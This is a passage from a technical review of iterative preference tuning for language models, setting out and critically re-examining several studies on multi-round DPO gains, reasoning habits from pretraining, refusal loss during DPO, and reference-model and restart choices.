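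SFT may suit weak models better because it needs only correct solutions and raises their probability directly. Plain DPO can lower that probability, which is already low for the few correct solutions a weak model produces.

Wu, Li and Liu propose a threshold for predicting whether DPO or SFT will do better. They define a model's "correct answer coverage" as the average share of correct solutions among its 50 samples, and recommend DPO above 0.5 and SFT below. The reported values are hard to reconcile with this definition. Llama 2 7B has a coverage of 0.54 on MBPP but solves only 19% of the tasks when it always takes the most likely token, and the two numbers should normally be close. A 50% threshold based on ordinary accuracy would wrongly favor SFT on MBPP, where all three models started below 50% and DPO did better with each, although the differences are within the noise.

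The size of some MATH gains is also uncertain. Figures in the conference version, Wu, Li and Liu (2025), imply that Mistral started at 13.9% rather than 11.6%, which would cut its DPO gain from 3.7 points to 1.4. All these scores come from the round that scored highest on the test itself, which tends to exaggerate gains.

### One round or several on Qwen and Llama

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger difference between model families. Each model wrote eight solutions to every MATH training problem, and the researchers paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. After one round of plain DPO, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it barely changed, from 25.4% to 25.7%. Using reward models to pick the pairs made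 little difference, with best results of 64.0%, 54.1% and 26.5%, respectively.

Llama may have gained less than Qwen2.5-7B partly because it had fewer pairs to train on. On a 500-problem sample of the MATH test, Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one correct solution in eight attempts for 88% of problems, and Llama did so for 48%. If the training problems were about as hard, at least half of them would have given Llama no pairs. But several thousand other problems could still have provided pairs, so the shortage alone would probably have reduced Llama's gain without nearly eliminating it.

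Another explanation, from Tu and colleagues, is that Qwen2.5 already had behaviors that training could strengthen, such as checking and revising its work, while Llama 3.1 did not. They did not test this themselves. The next section covers experiments on how pretraining affects such gains.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds, which they call epochs, although the model generated new solutions in each one. They chose the preference pairs with a reward model that grades each step of a solution, and updated this reward model every round with labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The average score rose from 56.7% to 62.7% after the first round, 64.0% after the second and 65.8% after the third.

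Again, about two-thirds of the gain came in round one. The later gains of 1.3 and 1.8 points could each be noise, since the standard error of their difference is about 1.5 points. More than half of the later improvement came from Minerva Math, a test with only 272 problems.

A longer run used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training. Six rounds on the same 8,000 problems, with pairs labelled using the known answers, raised its average on five tests from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models that other teams trained with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and problems, scored 48.8% and 47.7%. These scores are effectively equal, because two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The DPO run took about a day on four A800 processors.

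According to Tu and colleagues, this model had nearly stopped improving after three rounds. They then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally to 1.2, and they attribute further gains to the more varied solutions. A higher temperature can restore the supply of pairs. If it lowers a model's success rate on a problem from 95% to 85%, the chance that eight attempts yield a pair rises from 34% to 73%. The drawback is that the model would rarely make some of the new mistakes in normal use. Tu and colleagues report no run that kept the temperature at 0.7 for all six rounds, so the later gains may have come partly from the additional training.

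### When pass@1 rises but variety falls

Wu, Li and Liu doubt that such gains mean a model can solve harder problems. They took the test problems that Mistral 7B got wrong after the first SFT but right after later rounds, and gave the earlier model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the extra rounds mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

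This fits the theory, since an ideal round changes the probabilities of possible answers and cannot create new ones. But the test is very lenient, because a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 64 tries 96% of the time. Getting such a problem right reliably on the first try would be a large improvement for anyone who asks only once. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, even random guessing would almost always succeed within 64 tries.

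The runs of Tu and colleagues support the same conclusion without this selection of problems. In their one-round experiment, the average share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 1.5 points, from 74.2% to 75.8%, while pass@1 rose by 6.3 points. In the three-round run, they also drew 256 solutions per problem and scored the most common answer. That score rose from 67.0% to 70.0% in round one, then was 69.4% after round two and 71.1% after round three. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 may therefore have come from the model giving its usual answer more consistently.

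Llama 2 70B's accuracy by majority vote over 32 solutions rose from 70.7% to 88.7% across the four rounds, so its most common answer became correct on many more problems. Over the same rounds, the advantage of voting over a single answer fell from 15 percentage points to 7.

The variety of a model's solutions can shrink even while accuracy rises. Wu, Li and Liu measured variety in 50 solutions per problem from each round of the Mistral runs by counting distinct word sequences and distinct equations and by comparing the solutions' meanings. Variety fell with all three procedures, among correct and incorrect solutions alike. This may not matter to someone who needs one right answer, but the next round's pairs come from these same solutions. With fewer kinds of mistakes, each pair is more likely to repeat what earlier pairs taught.

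They also trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Repeated SFT and the alternating procedure lowered accuracy on these harder problems, while repeated DPO raised it. Wu, Li and Liu nevertheless argue that DPO improved results on easy problems at the expense of difficult ones, because the following measure rose over the rounds:

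$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}.$$

This ratio can rise even when accuracy on hard problems improves. If accuracy went from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 5% to 6% at level 5, the ratio would still grow from 0.875 to 0.88. The evidence that repetition reduces variety is stronger than the evidence that DPO harms generalisation.

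### New problems and labels without known answers

New problems can help when a set has become too easy, but problems with reliable answers are scarce. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, used model-generated answers instead. In the first round, they treated GPT-4o's answer to each problem as correct. In later rounds, they used the most common answer among solutions from the model being trained. They also compared partial solutions, preferring those from which the model more often reached the answer treated as correct.

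They ran this on Llama 3.1 8B and on Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model from Mistral, after SFT on 500,000 problems with solutions by GPT-4o. In the rounds that used the model's own labels, Llama got a new set of about 160,000 problems each round, while Mathstral reused the same 300,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Model | After SFT | GPT-4o's labels | Own labels, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
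|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, new problems | 53.8% | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mathstral, same problems | 61.4% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | – | – |

Jiao and colleagues believe that repeated DPO stalls for at least two reasons: the model's own labels stop improving, and fewer problems remain at the moderate difficulty that helps most, because more become too easy while the hardest stay unsolved. They see Llama's continued gains as support for adding new problems. They did not count the moderately difficult problems, but the shrinking number of ARC pairs in Pang and colleagues' runs is direct evidence of the shortage.

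The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The difference between two rounds has noise of about 1 point. None of Llama's single-round gains exceeds that, though its total gain of 2.8 points over five rounds probably does. The two runs also differ in model, problems and settings, and Llama's last round used four times as many partial solutions per problem as the earlier ones. Running Llama again on one fixed set of problems would have given a fair comparison.

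Jiao and colleagues tried training Mathstral on NuminaMath, the problem collection that had helped Llama, and saw no improvement. They explain that Mathstral had already trained on it. Problems that are new to a round may therefore have appeared in the model's earlier training, so a developer needs to know what that training included. This is one of the few cases where a specific part of a model's training history offers a plausible explanation for a missing gain, although the evidence comes from a single model.

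Llama 3.1 8B also appears in the study by Tu and colleagues, where one round of DPO had almost no effect. After SFT on 500,000 solutions, it started much higher here, at 53.8% on MATH compared with about 22% on the smaller sample of that test used in their study. Even after this SFT, its first preference round added only 1.2 points, and plain DPO on whole solutions added none, while Mathstral gained 5.3 points with the full method.

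Labelling by majority vote fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its solutions and one particular wrong answer in 50%, the vote labels the wrong answer as correct. Training then makes that answer more common, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problem. Similarly, a model rewarded for its own most likely answers becomes more confident in its mistakes.

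For programming tasks, Jiao and colleagues measured the quality of such labels. They had the model write several programs for each task, ran them on generated inputs, and treated the most common output as correct. The share of these outputs that were actually correct rose from 63% in the first round to 67% in the second, then stayed at 67%. Outputs derived from GPT-4o's programs were correct 82% of the time. The model trained with GPT-4o's labels solved 17.9% of test tasks after one round, compared with 17.4% for the model trained with its own, but both reached 19.1% after the third. Each round after the first also added a new set of tasks, which probably helped both runs.

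The repeated rounds also improved accuracy somewhat on hard problems. Jiao and colleagues selected 1,580 MATH test problems that Mathstral had got wrong after SFT, even by majority vote over 16 solutions. Its single-answer accuracy on these problems rose from 19.6% to 23.6% with GPT-4o's labels, and then to 24.6% and 26.7% with its own labels. Whether Wu, Li and Liu's concern about hard problems applies may therefore depend on the model and training set.

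### Comparing correct answers with one another

A problem can still yield pairs after the model solves it every time, as long as some correct answers are better than others. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A small language model rewrites a valid proof to improve one measure, for example by making it shorter, naming fewer outside results or dividing it into more self-contained parts.

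In each round, the model writes several versions of a proof. Some preference pairs contain a valid, improved proof and a failed attempt, as in the method of Pang and colleagues. Others contain two valid proofs, and the one that improves more is the chosen answer. Eight valid proofs with different scores give up to 28 pairs of this second kind, but would give none if the labels recorded only whether a proof is correct.

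Ahuja and colleagues use Pang and colleagues' loss, but they keep older proofs in a replay buffer and mix them with the new ones before forming pairs. Pang and colleagues trained only on each round's new solutions and suggested that reusing old ones might help. Ahuja and colleagues say the buffer keeps the model's output from collapsing and lets the model improve steadily over many rounds. They repeat the loop until the average improvement levels off or the compute budget runs out.

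A score finer than correct or incorrect brings back some of the problems of chat tuning. Lean guarantees that a rewritten proof is valid, but a shorter proof is not always easier to read or maintain. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not show whether maintainers of proof libraries would prefer the rewritten proofs.

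## Experiments that vary a model's training history

After one round of DPO on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B had gained about six points and Llama 3.1 8B almost nothing. The models' training histories could explain this difference in three separate ways. Earlier preference tuning may have already used up most of the gain. Pretraining may determine which answers a model can produce, so later training may have nothing good to reinforce. Or the final pretraining data may change how a model responds to tuning, even if it scores the same as other models beforehand.

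Comparing finished models, such as Llama and Mistral, cannot test these claims separately, because the models differ in all three ways at once. To test one claim, a study has to change one part of the training history and hold the rest constant. A handful of experiments do this, with varying success. Only one compares several rounds with a single round, and it used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning.

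### Earlier tuning and the gain that is left

In *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024) ran DPO on T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Google, and on Flan-T5-3B, a version also instruction-tuned on hundreds of datasets. The task was RadQA, in which a model reads a radiology report and copies out the words that answer a question.

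Both models first went through SFT on RadQA's training questions, then through one round of DPO. The chosen answer was always the correct one. Some rejected answers were mistakes made by models of the same kind trained on half of the data. Others came from rules, such as cutting the correct answer short or picking a random passage from the report. The table gives F1 scores on 894 test questions. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

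| Training | T5-3B | Gain | Flan-T5-3B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.29 | – | 76.38 | – |
| DPO, model's mistakes | 74.29 | 2.00 | 77.48 | 1.10 |
| DPO, rule-made mistakes | 74.03 | 1.74 | 77.40 | 1.02 |
| DPO, both kinds | 75.18 | 2.89 | 77.41 | 1.03 |

T5 gained more from DPO than Flan-T5 in every case. Al Nahian and Kavuluru link this to Flan-T5's instruction tuning, which had already put it more than a point above the best T5 model before any DPO. T5 also had more room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because its gains closed 6% to 10% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 4% to 5% for Flan-T5.

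The rule-made mistakes allow the fairest comparison, because both models trained on the same 3,716 pairs. T5's advantage with these pairs was only 0.7 points. The other pairs differed in content and number, with 3,280 for T5 and 3,089 for Flan-T5. With 894 questions, a single F1 score has a standard error of up to 1.5 points. Comparing one model before and after DPO on the same questions reduces this error, but the questions come from only about ten patients, which increases it.

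T5 gained more than Flan-T5 with three other loss functions as well as with DPO, but this adds little certainty because all the comparisons start from the same two SFT models. If T5's SFT run happened to turn out badly, every later gain would look large.

T5-large, a smaller model in the same study with 770 million parameters, started lowest, at 71.10, and gained only 0.1 to 0.5 points. This does not fit the idea that a low starting score leaves more to gain. Al Nahian and Kavuluru conclude that smaller models benefit less from DPO.

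A more basic problem is that Flan-T5's earlier training wasn't preference tuning. Its instruction tuning used no preference pairs and trained it to imitate example answers, as SFT does. If some of the hundreds of instruction-tuning datasets resembled RadQA, Flan-T5 may already have been trained on much the same task. The result suggests that earlier training on related tasks can leave less for one round of DPO to add, but it doesn't show that earlier preference tuning has the same effect, or how either model would respond to a second round.

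### Six methods on models that were already tuned

A more recent comparison initially seems to fill the gap. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback. The methods were PPO, DPO, GRPO, SimPO (which resembles DPO without a reference model), KTO (which learns from single answers labelled good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). The next table shows the MT-Bench scores out of ten, with GPT-5.4-mini as judge.

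| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from two collapses with ORPO, no score changed by more than 0.3 points. Each score is an average over only 80 conversation turns. If single-turn scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is a guess, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.4, so the small changes could all be noise.

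Sinha and colleagues label the starting models "Base", but these are public instruct checkpoints that their developers had already tuned. SmolLM3, for example, had been trained on preference pairs. The scores may have stayed flat because this earlier training had already produced the available gain, but the study has no model without that tuning for comparison.

The training was also light. It used LoRA, adjusting only small matrices added to the models' attention layers, and DPO used UltraFeedback's stored answers instead of new ones. An instruct model can still learn something from those stored answers, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the runs of Tsai and colleagues. The ORPO collapses probably came from the method or its settings more than from the models, since the other five methods left the same checkpoints intact.

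Sinha and colleagues mainly studied the models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using these activations alone. The classifier did worse on Llama and Qwen after DPO than before. They suggest that DPO may interfere with a representation of preferences left by instruction tuning. If so, earlier tuning would both leave less to gain from a new round and create a representation that the round could damage. Running the same test on pretrained-only versions of these models would help check this.

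Multi-round studies offer better evidence that earlier tuning can reduce later gains. When Pang and colleagues began their fourth round on GSM8K, their model differed from the original mainly in having been through three rounds on the same problems, and it gained almost nothing more. Tuning for one reward therefore reduces what further tuning for that reward can gain. It is still uncertain how much a developer's general tuning for helpfulness reduces the gain from later tuning on a researcher's somewhat different preferences.

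A direct test would give copies of one SFT checkpoint zero, one or three rounds of general preference tuning, then run the same new rounds on every copy. None of these studies did this, and neither did the DICE experiments, whose starting models had both already been through DPO.

### Reasoning habits from pretraining

Two pretrained models can differ sharply in how much they gain from training even when neither has had any preference tuning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

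Both models went through 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts at each puzzle and a reward that depends on solving it. This is reinforcement learning rather than preference tuning. It uses no pairs of answers and runs continuously instead of in separate rounds.

The two models started with similarly low scores. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Since both were base models, earlier preference tuning cannot explain the gap.

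Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked. They had GPT-4o-mini count four of them in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result along the way;
- backtracking, or giving up on an approach that is failing and trying another;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama rarely showed any of the four at any stage. Llama 3.1 70B generally used them more than the small Llama, but it also rarely backtracked.

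Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If one attempt in ten solves a puzzle by backtracking, a set of four attempts will include at least one such solution 34% of the time. If only one attempt in a thousand does so, the figure falls to 0.4%, and training will hardly ever have a chance to reward backtracking.

The evidence so far is a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama itself by fine-tuning it before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They used Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display particular habits.

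| Llama's priming data | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30% to 35% |
| Reasoning with all four habits | Similar to Qwen's or higher |
| Reasoning with all four habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |

The results with placeholder text show that longer answers alone do not help. Priming also worked with wrong solutions, so it probably did not work by teaching Llama the correct ones. Reinforcement learning then kept the useful habits. After priming with all four, Llama backtracked and verified more but used subgoals and backward chaining less.

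This is a much stronger design than comparing Qwen with Llama, because the pretrained model, the game and the later training stayed the same. It is less clear which habit made the difference, because every priming set that contained real reasoning included backtracking, alone or with other habits, and the two control sets contained no reasoning. A set of Claude's solutions without backtracking would have shown whether backtracking was necessary or whether any written-out search would be enough.

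Priming used Countdown puzzles, so it might have taught Llama something specific to that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also continued Llama's pretraining on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, which they filtered to emphasise the four habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, so changing the pretraining data can remove the gap. The experiment does not establish whether a lack of such text caused Llama's original weakness, because it added data to a finished model and did not retrain it from the beginning.

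A short fine-tuning stage taught Llama a useful behaviour that it had not learned in pretraining. This weakens the claim that pretraining determines what a model can do later. If a model stalls in the first round, adding examples of the missing behaviour may help more than running more rounds.

Tu and colleagues had offered the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B's small gain under DPO. That explanation is now more plausible, although the evidence comes from smaller models, one game and a different training method. The limit should matter most when all the preference pairs come from the model's own answers. If another model supplies some of the chosen answers, as GPT-4o did for Tsai and colleagues, the pairs can include behaviour the model would rarely produce on its own.

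### The last data before tuning

A model's next round may also depend on something that ordinary tests before tuning do not reveal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

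- ordinary educational web text;
- web text with a different quality filter;
- writing about values and how AI models should behave;
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text.

All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same single round of DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Lu and colleagues repeated the SFT and DPO with three random seeds.

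They did not measure how much DPO improved the models' answers. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, which DPO on UltraFeedback tends to reduce as a side effect of training for helpfulness. For a copy $c$, the loss of refusal is

$$E(c) = R_{\text{SFT}}(c) - R_{\text{DPO}}(c),$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses after each stage. A copy that merely started with a higher refusal rate would not look more resistant on this measure.

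The table gives averages over three sets of harmful requests. It includes a control that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

| Final pretraining data | Refusal after SFT | Points lost in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 87.6% | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 |

The copy trained on safety text refused slightly less often than the web-text copy after SFT, but its refusal rate fell 8.2 points less during DPO. This difference is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 1 point. The gap also appeared with a separate classifier that identifies refusals by meaning instead of by stock phrases such as "I cannot".

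In the final data, synthetic educational text gave partial protection, but mathematical text and the other web text did not help. Text about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had little overall effect, so the model was probably not just copying refusal phrases.

The order of training mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same web text, changing only the order. Averaged over the three sets, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy trained on it first.

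This is the best-controlled test of pretraining history among these studies, because the copies shared their first 49 billion tokens, their size and all of their later training. On Pythia-1B, a model from another family, the safety-text copy's refusal rate again fell less, by 10.5 points compared with 25.3 for the other copy, though its rate after SFT was nearly 5 points lower.

The experiment provides more limited evidence about gains from further rounds. DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost the same amount, and afterwards both ranked held-out preference pairs at about chance level. Lu and colleagues also trained both copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web-text copy reached 59.4% accuracy and the safety-text copy 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. The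 late pretraining data changed the side effects of tuning but had little effect on the gain on the trained task.

Side effects can still determine whether another round is worth running, because two models might show the same rise in win rate while one loses far more of something the developer wants to keep. Each copy went through only one round of DPO, so it is unknown whether the gap would grow, stay constant or close in later rounds. The result also shows that giving different models the same SFT, as Wang and colleagues did when comparing Llama, Qwen and Mistral, does not erase the effects of earlier training.

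The effect became much weaker when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining.

| Pretraining before the final data | Final data relative to earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points given above because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds.

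Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share of the final data. In support, they report that at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect but 5 million had almost none. However, the safety text also had less refusal to preserve at 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web-text copy still refused 84.7% of the requests in XSTest, one of the three sets, so it had lost at most about 15 points there, compared with 52 at the early checkpoint.

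This small effect does not show that developers of fully trained models can ignore their final data, because 500 million tokens is very little compared with 4 trillion. To match the early experiment's share of 1%, the final stage would need about 41 billion tokens, and Lu and colleagues did not test a stage of that size.

### One pass or six with the same final data

When several rounds of training produce a better model, the improvement may come from the earlier training or from the better data that the rounds helped create. *ABot-ER* (2026) includes a comparison that separates these two causes. It describes a 9-billion-parameter model that takes images and text and helps robots interpret scenes and plan actions. The model was trained with SFT on labelled examples, with no preference pairs.

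In each development round, the team evaluated the current model, traced its errors to faults in the training data and revised the data. Some faults were basic, such as labels for points in an image that used three incompatible coordinate formats, which taught the model conflicting ways to answer the same question.

The team trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one with a single pass on the final version of the data and the other through six rounds, the last of which used that same data. The table gives average scores on nine question-answering tests, scores on three planning tests and the average over all twelve.

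| Test | Single pass | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (average of nine) | 64.44 | 63.98 |
| ET-Plan | 66.34 | 63.52 |
| EB-ALFRED | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| EB-Habitat | 48.67 | 51.67 |
| Average of all twelve | 60.00 | 60.09 |

The overall averages are nearly equal, although the six-round copy had five times as much training. The single-pass copy did better on question answering and on ET-Plan, which requires a complete plan, while the six-round copy did better on the two tests that require a model to act step by step. These differences may be due to chance. EB-ALFRED has 300 episodes, so its 5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

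The two copies started from the same checkpoint and had the same final data, and the team compared them at the same point in the final pass. The six-round copy had more rounds and more total training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If that copy had a higher average, the extra training could have been the reason. Its average was not higher, so neither extra rounds nor extra training seems to have raised it.

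The development rounds were still useful because they improved the data used in the single pass. A model could benefit from that data without having been trained in every round. Consistent with this, most of the team's numbered development versions restarted from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous version. The team later trained models from 2 to 35 billion parameters on the finished data without repeating the rounds for each one.

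*ABot-ER*'s result may not carry over to preference tuning. Its examples came from public datasets and robot simulators, and a correct label stays correct whichever model trains on it. Preference pairs often consist of the current model's own answers and can become less useful as that model changes. In Rosset and colleagues' DNO experiments, a model trained in rounds did better on AlpacaEval than one trained in a single pass over the same pairs.

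## Changes that extend the gains beyond the first rounds

Developers can do little about a finished model's pretraining, but they can change how they run the next round. These changes also help test explanations for a plateau. If gains resume after changing one thing and keeping everything else the same, the earlier setup probably contributed to the plateau. The evidence is weaker if the change also helps a model that was still improving, because the change may just be a better method in general.

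### Longer answers and extra epochs

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. In round one they trained it on stored pairs made from the top two answers to each prompt in Nectar, a public preference dataset. In rounds two and three the current model generated two answers to each prompt, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference.

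To stop answers from growing, they added a length term to $z$ in the DPO loss from round two onwards:

$$z = \beta\,(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The term raises $z$ when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, which reduces how much the model learns from that pair. At the start of a round both shifts are zero, so if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, $z$ is 2 and the pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-z)$, is 0.12. The weight is 0.88 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, so the model starts by learning about seven times as much from such a pair.

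The term also has a simple meaning in an ideal round. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training fits $z$ to the difference in reward, $r_w - r_l$, so

$$\beta\,(s_w - s_l) = (r_w - \alpha|y_w|) - (r_l - \alpha|y_l|).$$

This is what ordinary DPO would learn from a reward of $r-\alpha|y|$, in which every 50 extra tokens cost one point.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length in characters |
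|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

The later gains of 12.7 and 8.4 points are well above the noise. Without the length penalty, the average answer reached about 5,600 characters by round three. The raw win rate was higher than with the penalty, at 57.6%, but the length-controlled rate was lower, at 45.5%. Ordinary iterative DPO was still improving on this benchmark, so the penalty mainly kept the gains from depending on length.

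Liu and colleagues also trained on the round-one pairs for more than one epoch and found no significant gain after the first. New rounds added 21 points over the same starting model, which suggests that a model soon learns most of what it can from old pairs. The comparison favours new rounds somewhat, because the round-one pairs came from other models and each contained two highly ranked answers. Extra epochs on the model's own round-two pairs would have been a fairer control.

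The case for further rounds is weaker on other benchmarks. On hard questions and mathematics, one round of DPO did better than three. One round scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard, while three rounds scored 20.7% with the length term and 18.1% without it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after one round to 66.4% and 65.8% respectively after three. The length-penalised model did better on MT-Bench, scoring 7.02 compared with 6.50 for one round of DPO.

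### A steadier reference model

To keep errors in a reset reference from carrying over into the next round, the experiments in *TPMM-DPO* replace it with a weighted average of the models from all earlier stages. If $\theta_k$ are the weights after round $k$, and $\theta_0$ are those after SFT, the reference for the next round is

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_k a_k\theta_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k a_k = 1.$$

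The method learns the shares $a_k$ from preference pairs so that the merged model favours the chosen answers. A bonus for spreading the shares keeps the average from reducing to a single model. The merged model is used only as a reference, and the final model is the one trained in the last round.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data and ran three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new answers, and the researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs to imitate annotators' mistakes. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. The round-three win rate was 31.6% with a simple average of past models as the reference and 38.8% with the learned average.

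They also varied the share of swapped labels. The next table shows win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge. Both methods have the same first round because there are no earlier rounds to merge.

| Labels swapped | Round 1, both methods | Round 2, ordinary | Round 3, ordinary | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
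| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |

Ordinary DPO improved in all three rounds when the labels were correct. It declined in round three only after the researchers added errors to the labels, so the decline is weak evidence about models trained on clean labels. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could also be chance. The fall against GPT-4.1-nano is more convincing evidence of a decline.

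Random labelling errors should slow learning without reversing it. If the annotator prefers an answer with probability $P$ and a share $p$ of labels is swapped, that answer is labelled as preferred with probability $p+(1-2p)P$. At $p=0.1$, an answer the annotator always prefers is still labelled as preferred 90% of the time. The model probably gets worse only if it also fits individual wrong labels, as it might if trained too long on too few pairs.

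The merged reference also helped with clean labels, by 7 points in round three, so stopping the build-up of label errors cannot be its only benefit. It may also direct training towards pairs that the model still gets wrong. If training continues from the latest model, that model often separates a pair better than the older, merged reference does. Such a pair starts with $z$ above zero and gets less weight.

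The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers compared six strengths for the spreading bonus, which gave win rates from 63.0% to 68.4%, and reported the best as their main result. Because they picked that strength using the same test, 68.4% is probably somewhat too high.

### What carries over when training restarts

Changing the starting checkpoint tests whether faults accumulate in the model's weights. In *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, the researchers first gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later cycle of DPO, the latest model generated the chosen answers and the initial model generated the rejected ones. Nobody judged quality, so the pairs always favoured the latest model's answers.

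When training continued from the latest model, the optimism and the mystical tone grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded.

A small calculation shows why. Let $a$ be how far the latest model is from the initial one in the direction of the trait, and suppose one cycle moves a model by $c\,a$ in that direction.

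$$\text{continuing: } a \to (1+c)\,a, \qquad \text{restarting: } a \to c\,a.$$

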